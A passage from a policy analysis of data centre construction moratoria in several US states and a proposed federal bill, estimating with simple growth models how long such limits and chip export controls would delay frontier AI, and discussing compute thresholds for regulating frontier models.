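| Texas grid pause | 75 MW and above | Approval to start drawing power | Completion of an audit | No sign that it has ended (28 November) |
| Texas permit pause | Data centres seeking state permits | State environmental permits | Completion of the same audit | Ended in mid-November |

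Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that New York's moratorium order is not a blanket ban on construction. Towns can still grant their own approvals, and a project can go ahead if it needs only routine state registrations or if the state had declared its application complete before the order.

WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said New York had 30 applications pending. It also reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to a stricter bill that the legislature passed in June. The bill would impose its own one-year moratorium on certain permits, and it passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center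 Moratorium* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill was still on its way to the governor on 2 December.

Maine's bill would have reached further because it bound local governments as well as state agencies. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it over one project, a data centre at a former paper mill in Jay. She supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted that project, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The legislature sustained the veto, and the project later fell through, O'Connor reported in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*.

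Legislators lost a statewide law because it did not exempt one project, which was never built. They would have given up very little by exempting it, and the same is probably true of most exemptions for work already under way, as long as the text names the projects. Legislators may get another chance, since Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said she would sign a ban, and *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026) describes a plan for new legislation in the session that opened in December.

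Texas restricted data centres through their access to the grid. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, paused both its approvals for large data centres to start drawing power and its first group study of large users. In September, Abbott also halted data centres' environmental permits. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the permit pause ended in mid-November, but the grid pause had apparently not ended by 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

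Grid connections are a strong point of control because a finished data centre is useless without electricity. But a developer can generate its own power with gas turbines. Those turbines need air pollution permits, so a state that wants a tight limit should control both grid connections and turbine permits.

Regulators can also keep issuing permits during a pause. Campaigners noticed in October that Texas was still clearing some data centre construction permits. The environmental regulator then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants file on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Soon after the pause ended, the regulator gave SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data centre, as Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported. By then Abbott had lost the 3 November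 election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium and takes office in January.

### How long the limit lasts and what ends it

A limit can end on a date, when officials finish a study, or when the legislature passes another law. Maine chose a date. Legislators in New Mexico are discussing an 18-month limit, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch of proposed data* (2026) reported that one Republican senator in New Hampshire wants a pause until the end of 2027 and the Republican governor wants one lasting years.

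New York tied its pause to an environmental impact statement, but lawyers describe its timing differently. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says the order has no fixed deadline, while Anderson Kill says the state has 12 months to submit the statement. Both could be right if the statement has a deadline but the pause continues when officials miss it. An unclear ending is a flaw in any limit, because a developer who expects the pause to end next summer will keep the land and wait.

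The federal bill would last until Congress passes one or more laws that expressly end it and ensure all of the following:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten health, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses.
3. New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and they receive no subsidies.
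4. Affected communities can reject new data centres, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

Of the conditions for ending the construction freeze, only the requirement that products be approved before release deals directly with dangerous AI. This would replace the freeze with a deployment rule, and Congress could meet the condition without restricting dangerous training runs or companies' internal use of unreleased models.

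The other conditions make the moratorium much harder to end. Senators who agreed on AI testing could still disagree about union labour, and construction would stay paused. Some supporters may like that, because it gives the industry a reason to accept all the demands. Purser thinks combining so many problems makes it less likely that Congress solves any of them.

The conditions are weaker than they look because one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. Their main effect would be to change who benefits when Congress does nothing. Today AI companies do, but under the bill they would need Congress to act. A safety-focused draft could achieve the same effect with a much shorter list of conditions, such as a working system of pre-release testing and a rule on internal deployment.

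### Where blocked projects go

A developer who can't build in one place may build in another. If a limit blocks an amount B of computing capacity and a proportion d of it reappears elsewhere, the limit prevents only

B × (1 − d)

New York's 30 pending applications total at least 1.5 gigawatts if every project meets the 50-megawatt minimum. If developers rebuild 90% of that in other states, the order prevents 0.15 gigawatts and delays the rest by however long the moves take. The actual share displaced, d, is unknown, so the argument about displacement relies on examples.

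Purser's main example is Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 over energy and land. Construction in the region continued, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have together committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This shows that one small country's pause doesn't stop its neighbours from building, but not how much construction the pause moved to them. Those countries have cheaper land and large markets of their own, so the companies would have built a lot there anyway. A proper estimate would need to compare those countries' growth with what investors had planned before 2019.

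xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran its first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines that residents and environmental groups opposed. It then put turbines for its next Memphis site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different state regulator was responsible, and later chose Southaven for another data centre. But Tennessee had no construction limit, xAI also kept building in Memphis, and Southaven had a former power plant to offer, so the case is better evidence about air permits than about moratoria.

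In August, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests from more than 1,800 projects for over 474 gigawatts of power, around five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. About 90% of the projects were data centres. The chair of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Developers probably reserve places in several queues and build wherever they can get power first. If so, a company that New York turns away often has another site in preparation, which suggests a high value of d for a single state.

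The same queue is also evidence that power is scarce. If the other site gets its connection two years later than the New York site would have, the state's limit has delayed that capacity even though the project moved. Estimating how long a construction limit would delay frontier AI requires knowing its effect on capacity across the whole industry, which can't be inferred from the cases above.

Developers also find it harder to move projects elsewhere as more states restrict construction. Purser expected moratoria in Democratic states to push data centres towards conservative areas with looser rules. Since then, Abbott, a Republican, has paused projects in Texas, and New Hampshire's Republican governor has promised to work for a moratorium. New Mexico's governor-elect has pledged an executive order on her first day. Developers still have many other states to choose from, but Texas alone could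 matter more than several small states together.

### A national limit with chip export controls

Under a national limit, developers could not avoid the rules by moving to another state, but they could still build abroad. Purser points to the Gulf, and Middle Eastern capacity is projected to grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 over five years. That increase equals about 3% of the 66.4 gigawatts of projects that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has conditionally placed in its top tier of most credible requests. A ban in the United States would make Gulf governments build faster, and some of the Texas projects will never happen. Even so, other countries would need years to replace most of the lost construction.

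They would also need chips, which the bill's export clause would restrict. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The clause also covers resale between foreign countries and transfers within a single foreign country. It could be effective because American companies design most of the best AI chips, and existing controls on China already reach some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

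So the reply to Purser's displacement argument is fairly strong for a national limit. An American developer couldn't build at home and couldn't equip a new site in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia with Nvidia's chips. Some gaps would remain:

- Chips already abroad could stay in use.
- The clause covers hardware, so a foreign company could still rent American chips over the internet.
- Smugglers would have more customers.
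- Chinese manufacturers could sell to countries that lost access to American chips.

The clause also sets an odd test for foreign countries, which qualify for chips by having laws like those on the bill's list of conditions, including the ones on jobs, subsidies and union labour. A country that banned all data centre construction but had no such labour rules would get no chips, while one with all the required laws could import chips and build freely even as American construction stayed frozen. Perhaps no country would qualify in practice, in which case the clause would cut off every country, including Britain and Japan.

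Purser opposes these conditions but favours aggressive chip export controls without them. She argues that the United States should use its leverage over chips to secure international coordination on AI safety, rather than use up a narrow lead by pressing American labour and environmental priorities on other countries. Her objection is a reason to rewrite the clause rather than drop it. The clause could allow chip exports to countries that place similar limits on construction, or to those that require safety testing before models are released. An ally could meet either condition in a reasonable time.

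### The objection about China

The usual objection to a national limit is that China would keep building while the United States stopped. Chinese companies might then lead in AI, and the American government would have less influence over how the technology develops.

The objections about China and displacement are strongest against different laws. If New York's pause moves a data centre to Ohio, America loses no compute to China. Displacement is less of a concern under a federal limit that stops growth, but losing ground to China is a greater one. A critic of a particular law should decide which effect to expect from it.

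How soon would China catch up in compute? Suppose American developers have r times as much compute as Chinese ones, a limit freezes the American stock completely, and the Chinese stock grows by a factor of g each year. The two are equal after

t = ln r / ln g

years. Take r = 5 as an illustration. If China's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the world's recent pace, it catches up in about 1.8 years. If export controls hold its growth to a factor of 1.5, which is only a guess, it needs about four years. On these assumptions a one-year limit leaves a clear American lead, while an indefinite one eventually gives it up. The federal bill is indefinite.

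The answer to the objection therefore depends largely on export controls, whose effect is disputed. Purser thinks they preserve the American lead in the short run but in the long run push China to make more efficient chips and depend less on foreign suppliers. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so the bill would add little there directly. It would mainly affect other countries whose data centres Chinese companies might use.

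The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders makes the bolder claim that the export ban will "stop a global race" to build dangerous AI. The ban might slow most participants, but it can't stop a country that makes its own chips.

Supporters of a limit also reply that an AI system nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. A lead is valuable only if the leader uses it to be more careful, and a company racing to stay ahead may not. This argument is persuasive about loss of control, but less so about military or political uses of AI, where it matters a great deal which government has the stronger systems. People who worry mostly about loss of control will therefore be much less troubled by losing a lead than people who worry mostly about those uses.

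The most promising approach is to make the limit reciprocal. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. Yet the bill's conditions for ending the moratorium don't depend on what other countries do. A revised bill could limit the moratorium to one year and allow an extension only if China accepts a comparable limit that inspectors can verify.

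## Estimating how long a construction limit would delay frontier AI

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing for a year, frontier AI would fall about seven months behind schedule on the simplest assumptions. A national construction limit would probably delay developers by less than that in its first year, and a ban in one state might delay them by hours. These estimates come from a short calculation, and much of the disagreement about them is over which inputs to use.

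### The basic calculation

Developers make models more capable by using more training compute and by finding methods that get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how much the methods get out of each operation. If a developer can match last year's results with a third of the compute, A has tripled. Multiplying A by training compute, T, gives effective compute, which is how much compute the developer would have needed to get the same results with the old methods.

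In a normal year T grows by a factor g_T and A by a factor g_A, so effective compute grows by g_T × g_A. If T stands still for a year, only the growth in A remains. The delay in months is the part of the year's growth that developers lose, on a logarithmic scale:

delay = 12 × ln g_T / (ln g_T + ln g_A)

Suppose compute normally grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold in a normal year but only 3-fold in a year when compute is frozen, which delays progress by 12 × ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 7.1 months. If efficiency grows 6-fold instead, the delay is about 5.7 months, because better methods account for more of the progress. Both figures are illustrative and at the high end, because they assume that no developer finds any extra compute for training.

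The real growth rates are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates, many of them from Epoch AI. Training compute for leading models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, although there is little data on models since 2024. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The low ones cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, while the highest covers every stage of training.

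| Yearly growth in efficiency | Delay if compute normally grows 4-fold | Delay if compute normally grows 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 9.3 months | 9.6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 7.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 3-fold | 6.7 months | 7.1 months |
| 6-fold | 5.2 months | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |

The choice between 4 and 5 hardly changes the estimated delay, but the efficiency estimate affects it a lot. A company's own efficiency figure would be the most useful, but Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns.

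With 5-fold and 3-fold growth, progress during the freeze is about 41% of its usual speed. A model that would have arrived after three months arrives after a little over seven months. If compute returns to its old growth rate when the limit ends, frontier AI stays seven months behind its earlier path.

### Where developers could find more training compute

Any growth in training compute that continues under the limit shortens the delay. Training compute normally grows 15-fold a year, so each doubling shortens the delay by 12 × ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 3.1 months, and a developer needs almost four doublings to offset a one-year freeze.

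Some of the growth in training compute has not depended on new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Developers must have made up the difference by training for longer or using a larger share of the chips. If they can keep doing so, training compute will still grow about 1.5-fold during the one-year freeze, and the delay falls from 7.1 months to 5.3. With Epoch AI's other figure for growth in raw capacity, 2.6-fold a year, the delay falls to 4.2 months.

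If the law allows upgrades, installing more efficient chips in existing halls could double compute again. Frontier companies could also outbid other users for existing compute. OpenAI had only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could double its use without any new data centres. But if every frontier company tried this at once, they would mostly push up the price of renting chips.

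Moving chips from customers to research would do only a little to offset a construction limit. Customers account for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, so moving their share to research would multiply research compute by at most 1.37. That increase is worth 1.4 months, and the company would have no product to sell.

Research experiments are a much bigger reserve of compute. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and about 90% on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company with that split could make its final run five times larger by giving it half of all research and development compute, which would replace a year of normal growth.

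The company would then have only 56% as much compute for experiments, and its methods would improve more slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how AI progress depends on compute, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. If experiments follow the same rule, efficiency would improve at about 75% of its usual pace, and the company would lose a little over one month instead of seven. Companies presumably devote so much compute to experiments because they expect better results from them than from bigger final runs, so they would shift compute away from experiments only under pressure. The shift also works only once, because the next year even the whole research budget would allow just one more doubling.

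If a state stops issuing permits but lets builders finish projects already under way, most of the delay comes later. Next year's data centres open on time, and the shortfall begins when the blocked ones would have opened. Developers can use the time before then to buy better chips and find other sites. The federal bill would constrain them much sooner because it also stops work on half-finished sites.

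A limit can remove only growth that would otherwise have happened. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025 (Korolov, 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). The count doesn't translate into months of AI progress, since it combines delays with cancellations and measures dollars. But if such obstacles would already have limited training compute to doubling in a given year, a complete freeze that year would delay frontier AI by 4.6 months instead of 7.1.

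### Better methods also need compute

The basic calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate when compute stops growing. This is doubtful, because researchers find out which methods work by running experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the link with

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as methods advance. If efficiency and experiment compute have both been growing about threefold a year, λ and β must be roughly equal.

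In the simple case where both are 1, the speed of improvement depends only on E. If E stays constant, efficiency gains the same amount every year instead of tripling. Starting from 1, it reaches 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three. The first year of a complete freeze then delays AI by 8.7 months, the second by about 10 and the third by nearly 11, so a long freeze causes more delay per year than a short one. Developers will also have used up most of their compute reserves by the second year.

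Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower compute growth would affect time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The researchers derive that time horizons grow in proportion to research and development compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

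The paper's evidence is limited. It checks whether time horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same training methods. One common slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for inefficiently trained models. That supports the part of the theory about training compute, but it doesn't test whether fewer experiments slow the search for methods, which matters most here. For simplicity, the paper's theoretical model also leaves out any contribution to progress from researchers, whether human or AI.

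*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted a milder effect. It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and developers to partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also suggested that training models to act as agents would speed up the trend. Progress of that kind may depend on compute much less than the proportional model implies.

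Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, points out that changes to pre-training take a lot of compute to test, because developers need a large run to tell whether they work at scale. Developers can test new prompts or new harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools, with little compute. A construction limit would therefore slow improvements to pre-training the most, while agents built on existing models would keep improving.

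A strictly enforced one-year national limit on construction, with export controls that stop developers from building abroad, would probably delay frontier AI by two to six months. This estimate is more a judgement than a result. The delay would be about four months if compute still doubled once despite the limit, and about one month if it doubled twice. Slower progress in methods could then add as much as a month and a half.

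### Narayanan's estimate for a single state

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year data centre ban in one state would probably delay AI by about 5 to 10 hours. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental impact and worries about advanced AI, reports the estimate and says it assumes, among other things, that developers don't build any of the blocked data centres elsewhere.

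If a state's ban blocks a proportion s of the world's new compute in a year, total compute grows by a factor of 5 − 4s instead of 5. For small s, the resulting delay is about 2,600 × s hours. A delay of 5 to 10 hours therefore corresponds to a ban in a state with 0.2 to 0.4% of the world's new compute.

If three quarters of new compute went to the United States and the 50 states shared it equally, each would have 1.5%, and a construction ban in one state would delay frontier AI by about 39 hours. A ban in a state with 15%, which might be about right for Texas in a busy year, could cause a delay of around 17 days. If developers then rebuilt 90% of the blocked capacity in other states, the delay would be less than two days, not counting the time it takes to move.

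Narayanan's figure may be several times too low for an average state and far too low for the largest, but his conclusion holds for nearly all states. The delay from a one-state ban is not a good reason to support it. Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strong export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

### Whether a limit would affect customers more than training

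Masley also argues that construction limits mostly hurt deployment, making AI slower, more expensive and less available to the public while the training runs that worry him continue. He gives no data on how companies divide their compute, but the figures for Anthropic allow a rough test of his claim.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 27 to serve customers and 73 for research. It plans to grow to 330 units in a year with the same split, which would give customers 89 and research 241. If a limit blocks a few of the 230 planned new units, the company can still give research its full 241 by giving customers slightly fewer than 89. Masley's claim is plausible for limits this small, which include most local and state bans.

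The company can't fully make up for a large cut by taking capacity from customers. If the limit blocks more than 89 of the new units (39%), research falls short of its plan even if customers get nothing. Under a complete freeze, research could have at most 100 of the 241 units it expected. A national limit would therefore slow research as well as deployment. The company would probably still keep many of its customers for the revenue.

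A company with a larger customer business than Anthropic's could protect its research more easily. Research and inference compute are also getting harder to separate. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Running these models is technically inference, but it serves research. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's figure, found no data on how much laboratories spend on this kind of inference.

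Masley also thinks a restriction would matter more at a frontier training campus than at other sites. There are perhaps a dozen of these campuses, and as far as he knows, local opposition has not blocked any of them. He is probably right in the short run, since scattered inference sites can't easily take over a large training run. But some experiments don't need a giant campus, and a company that loses an inference site may have to serve customers from chips its researchers were using.

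### What a freeze stores up, and what continued building does

A construction limit can create an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump once the limit ends. By the basic calculation, researchers would still improve their methods about 3-fold during a one-year freeze, or roughly five months of normal progress. If compute then returned to its old path within three months, developers would make ten months of progress in that time. Testers and regulators would have less than a third of the usual time to deal with each improvement.

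Some efficiency gains could arrive all at once after a freeze. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues suggesting that pre-training efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some methods help mainly in larger training runs, researchers might discover them during the freeze but get most of the benefit only when larger clusters open.

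Three months is a pessimistic assumption, though, because compute could recover that fast only if manufacturers kept making chips, someone stored them, and finished buildings with power connections were ready. If recovery took a year, progress would run at about 1.6 times its normal speed for that year. Legislators could prevent most of the jump by capping how fast each company may add compute after the limit ends.

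Continued building creates an overhang of chips, so if someone develops a dangerous system, more copies of it can run at once. Suppose the system needs 15 times today's effective compute. On current trends, it arrives in a year, when the chip stock is 3.3 times as large as today. If the stock stays at today's size and methods still improve 3-fold a year, the system arrives after nearly two and a half years.

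The difference in copies would be smaller than this implies. By the usual rule, a model's best size grows with the square root of its training compute, so the system from the larger run would need about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much compute to run. A stock 3.3 times as large would then support about 1.5 times as many copies. Over two years of continued building, that advantage would grow to about 2.2 times. This is a modest argument for a limit, and it gets stronger the longer building continues.

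Which overhang is worse depends on which risk people fear. A burst of progress after a freeze is worse for those who think society needs time to adapt to each new model. The chip overhang worries people who expect one particular system to be dangerous as soon as it exists, because they have reason to want fewer chips in the world when it is built.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All the estimates so far assume that researchers' productivity stays steady. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating more and more AI development to AI systems, and that with enough compute this trend points to a system that can design its own successor. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. If AI gets good enough at finding better methods, it could make up for the compute that a construction limit blocks.

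Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would speed up by itself with no growth in compute or human staff. They follow a loop in which better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further methods. The loop sustains an acceleration if

(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They take the return to research as about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A given percentage rise in efficiency adds 6.5 times as much to capability on their scale, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

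They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. This is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they think the real value has been rising recently.

The table applies this to a freeze in the simple case above, where all research compute stays constant. It assumes that the loop keeps the same strength throughout, even if experiments are in short supply.

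| Gain in research productivity per index point | Loop strength | Efficiency growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 9% (estimate for 2026) | 0.6 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 15% (threshold) | 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 18% | 1.2 | 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 12-fold |

At 9%, progress in methods slows each year, so a construction limit keeps much of its effect. At 18%, methods alone would bring nearly as much progress in the third year as compute and methods together bring in a normal year today. AI would still advance more slowly than without the limit, but its progress would no longer be slow in absolute terms.

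A shortage of compute would weaken the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research if those systems, like human researchers, have to wait for experiments. The evidence on this is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, found in one version of its model that research labour can replace compute, and in another that each is of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a construction limit.

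AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Under a freeze, a company that wants more of them has to take compute from experiments, final training runs or customers, which is a reason to expect the limit to constrain even automated research to some extent. METR (2026), a research note, lists several such bottlenecks but says that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming, that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out, and that its own calibration is a very loose first draft.

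For policy, the comparison of 9% with 15% matters more than a more precise estimate of compute growth. A limit lasting several years could delay frontier AI substantially if the loop is still well below the threshold, but will delay it much less if the loop passes the threshold soon.

### Danger may come before the limit has an effect

The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* objects that AI could become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe before a shortage of data centre capacity slows progress. This is a serious possibility, because the companies have large reserves of compute and a permit pause starts to limit compute only when the blocked sites would have opened.

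*Agreements Have a Clock* makes it possible to put numbers on the timing. It follows capability, F, from an AI that can automate coding (F = 0) to one that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field (F = 1). The pace of progress is

φ(F) × √(research compute)

where φ(F), the productivity of research, becomes ten times as high between the two points. Compute doubles every six months. With these assumptions the whole journey takes about 18 months, and because progress keeps speeding up, the second half takes only about 3 of them.

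If research compute is frozen from the start, the same equations give a total time of about 32 months, 14 months longer than without a freeze. A freeze that starts at the halfway point adds only about eight days, because by then the AI models are improving research so quickly that the missing growth in compute hardly matters. The numbers in the equations are assumptions, not laboratory measurements. But in any process that speeds up this sharply, a later freeze causes less delay, because less time remains for growth in compute to make a difference.

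A construction limit is therefore a poor emergency measure, because it has to be binding well before anyone sees the danger it is meant to address. Supporters could reasonably reply that this is a reason to pass one now. If automated research is still a few years away, an early limit would indeed delay frontier AI for much longer than a late one. But if it is only months away, the limit would come too late, and only a rule that stops training itself would work fast enough.

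### What the extra time is worth

A delay of a few months matters only if people use the time. Brookings argues that moratoriums work only if officials spend the pause gathering data, improving transparency and getting legislators, companies and residents to work together. Brookings is writing about conflict over local development, but the same is true of AI safety, although the work to be done during the pause would be different.

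If a one-year national limit delayed frontier AI by four months, that would be enough time to run many automated safety experiments, test a new model properly, or move its weights to a more secure facility. Congress could pass a new law in that time only if legislators had already written and negotiated most of it. The Senate's moratorium bill has already spent more than four months in committee.

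The capabilities researchers whom safety advocates want to slow down also get the extra four months, and as chips become scarcer, developers have more reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. Without a plan for using the time, a limit could end with better methods, a backlog of data centres ready to open, and regulators who know no more about frontier models than when it began.

The delay is more useful if specific work has to happen before the limit ends. A law could require laboratories to move a set share of their frozen compute to safety research and fund independent testers from the first day. It could also release new capacity in stages as the testers finish their work. New York's order includes none of these measures. The federal bill makes product approval a condition for resuming construction, but it doesn't assign anyone to build an approval system during the pause.

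## Drafting rules on models and their training

A government that wants an approval system for AI models has to decide which developers to cover, what they must do before and during training, and what a regulator may do if they don't comply. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a stricter US federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block both releases and training runs. Amodei rejects stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes his outline as more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

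### Which developers the rule covers

Many of these rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule covers a model or its developer. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. A threshold is practical because developers have to plan their compute in advance, so officials can apply the rule before training begins. Belfield adds that only a few companies can afford training runs this large, once or twice a year each, and that complying would cost little compared with the run itself.

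At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly $140 million if an hour costs $2 to rent. But better methods make the same capability cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model needs only

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

two years from now, at a cost of about $15 million. That is barely above the EU's threshold and a ninth of California's. The table covers the range of efficiency estimates from the previous section.

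| Years from now | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

This suggests lowering the threshold over time, yet Belfield expects governments to raise it so that it keeps covering only a small number of frontier systems. If the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year, a threshold meant to track them reaches 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability falls to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, less than a two-hundredth of that figure.

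The rising threshold suits someone who mainly fears systems more capable than any before them, while the falling one suits someone who fears that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, because that help is no less dangerous when the models that can give it become cheaper to train. A law could use both, requiring developers above the rising threshold to get approval to train and those above only the falling one to pass a standard set of biological and cyber tests.

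The EU's law can adapt without new legislation. The Commission may change the threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware, and it may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to be classed as a systemic risk. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

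Even a well-maintained threshold misses some ways to build a capable model. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), and the stronger model's training compute doesn't count towards the small model's total. A model can also make up for less training by using more compute on each answer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the simple hypothesis that performance stays the same when either training compute or the compute used to run a model is halved and the other is doubled. If that holds, a developer could train with a tenth of the threshold compute and match a model trained at the threshold by using ten times as much compute to run its own.

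A law can avoid these problems by using capability as the trigger. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would set obligations according to what a system can do. Amodei also wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on compute, but he proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A model's capabilities are certain only after training, so this trigger works well for deciding whether to release a model but badly for deciding whether to start training it. Developers can forecast capability from smaller runs, but a regulator would then have to argue with them about the forecast.

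Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes the opposite view to Amodei and favours caps on the compute that companies may use for AI research and development. He doesn't think the science of risk assessment is good enough yet to avoid contested judgements about which models are too dangerous. A cap mostly requires counting compute, which is an advantage as long as risk assessment has this weakness.

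A law can also use company size to decide which developers it covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a federal discussion draft in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act later came from it. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the draft covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. Revenue is easy to check, and a company can't avoid the rule by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. But the rule would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. It would also miss a company with modest sales that spends $15 million two years from now to match a model that needs approval today.

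That draft requires both conditions, which exempts small firms but also every other developer that meets only one. Research spending would be a better measure of size than revenue, since it would also capture laboratories with no customers. A rule could cover any company above a certain research budget, plus any model above the compute threshold, and reserve the expensive duties for developers that meet both tests. California already does something similar. Every developer of a frontier model has to report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risk.

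### What developers have to do

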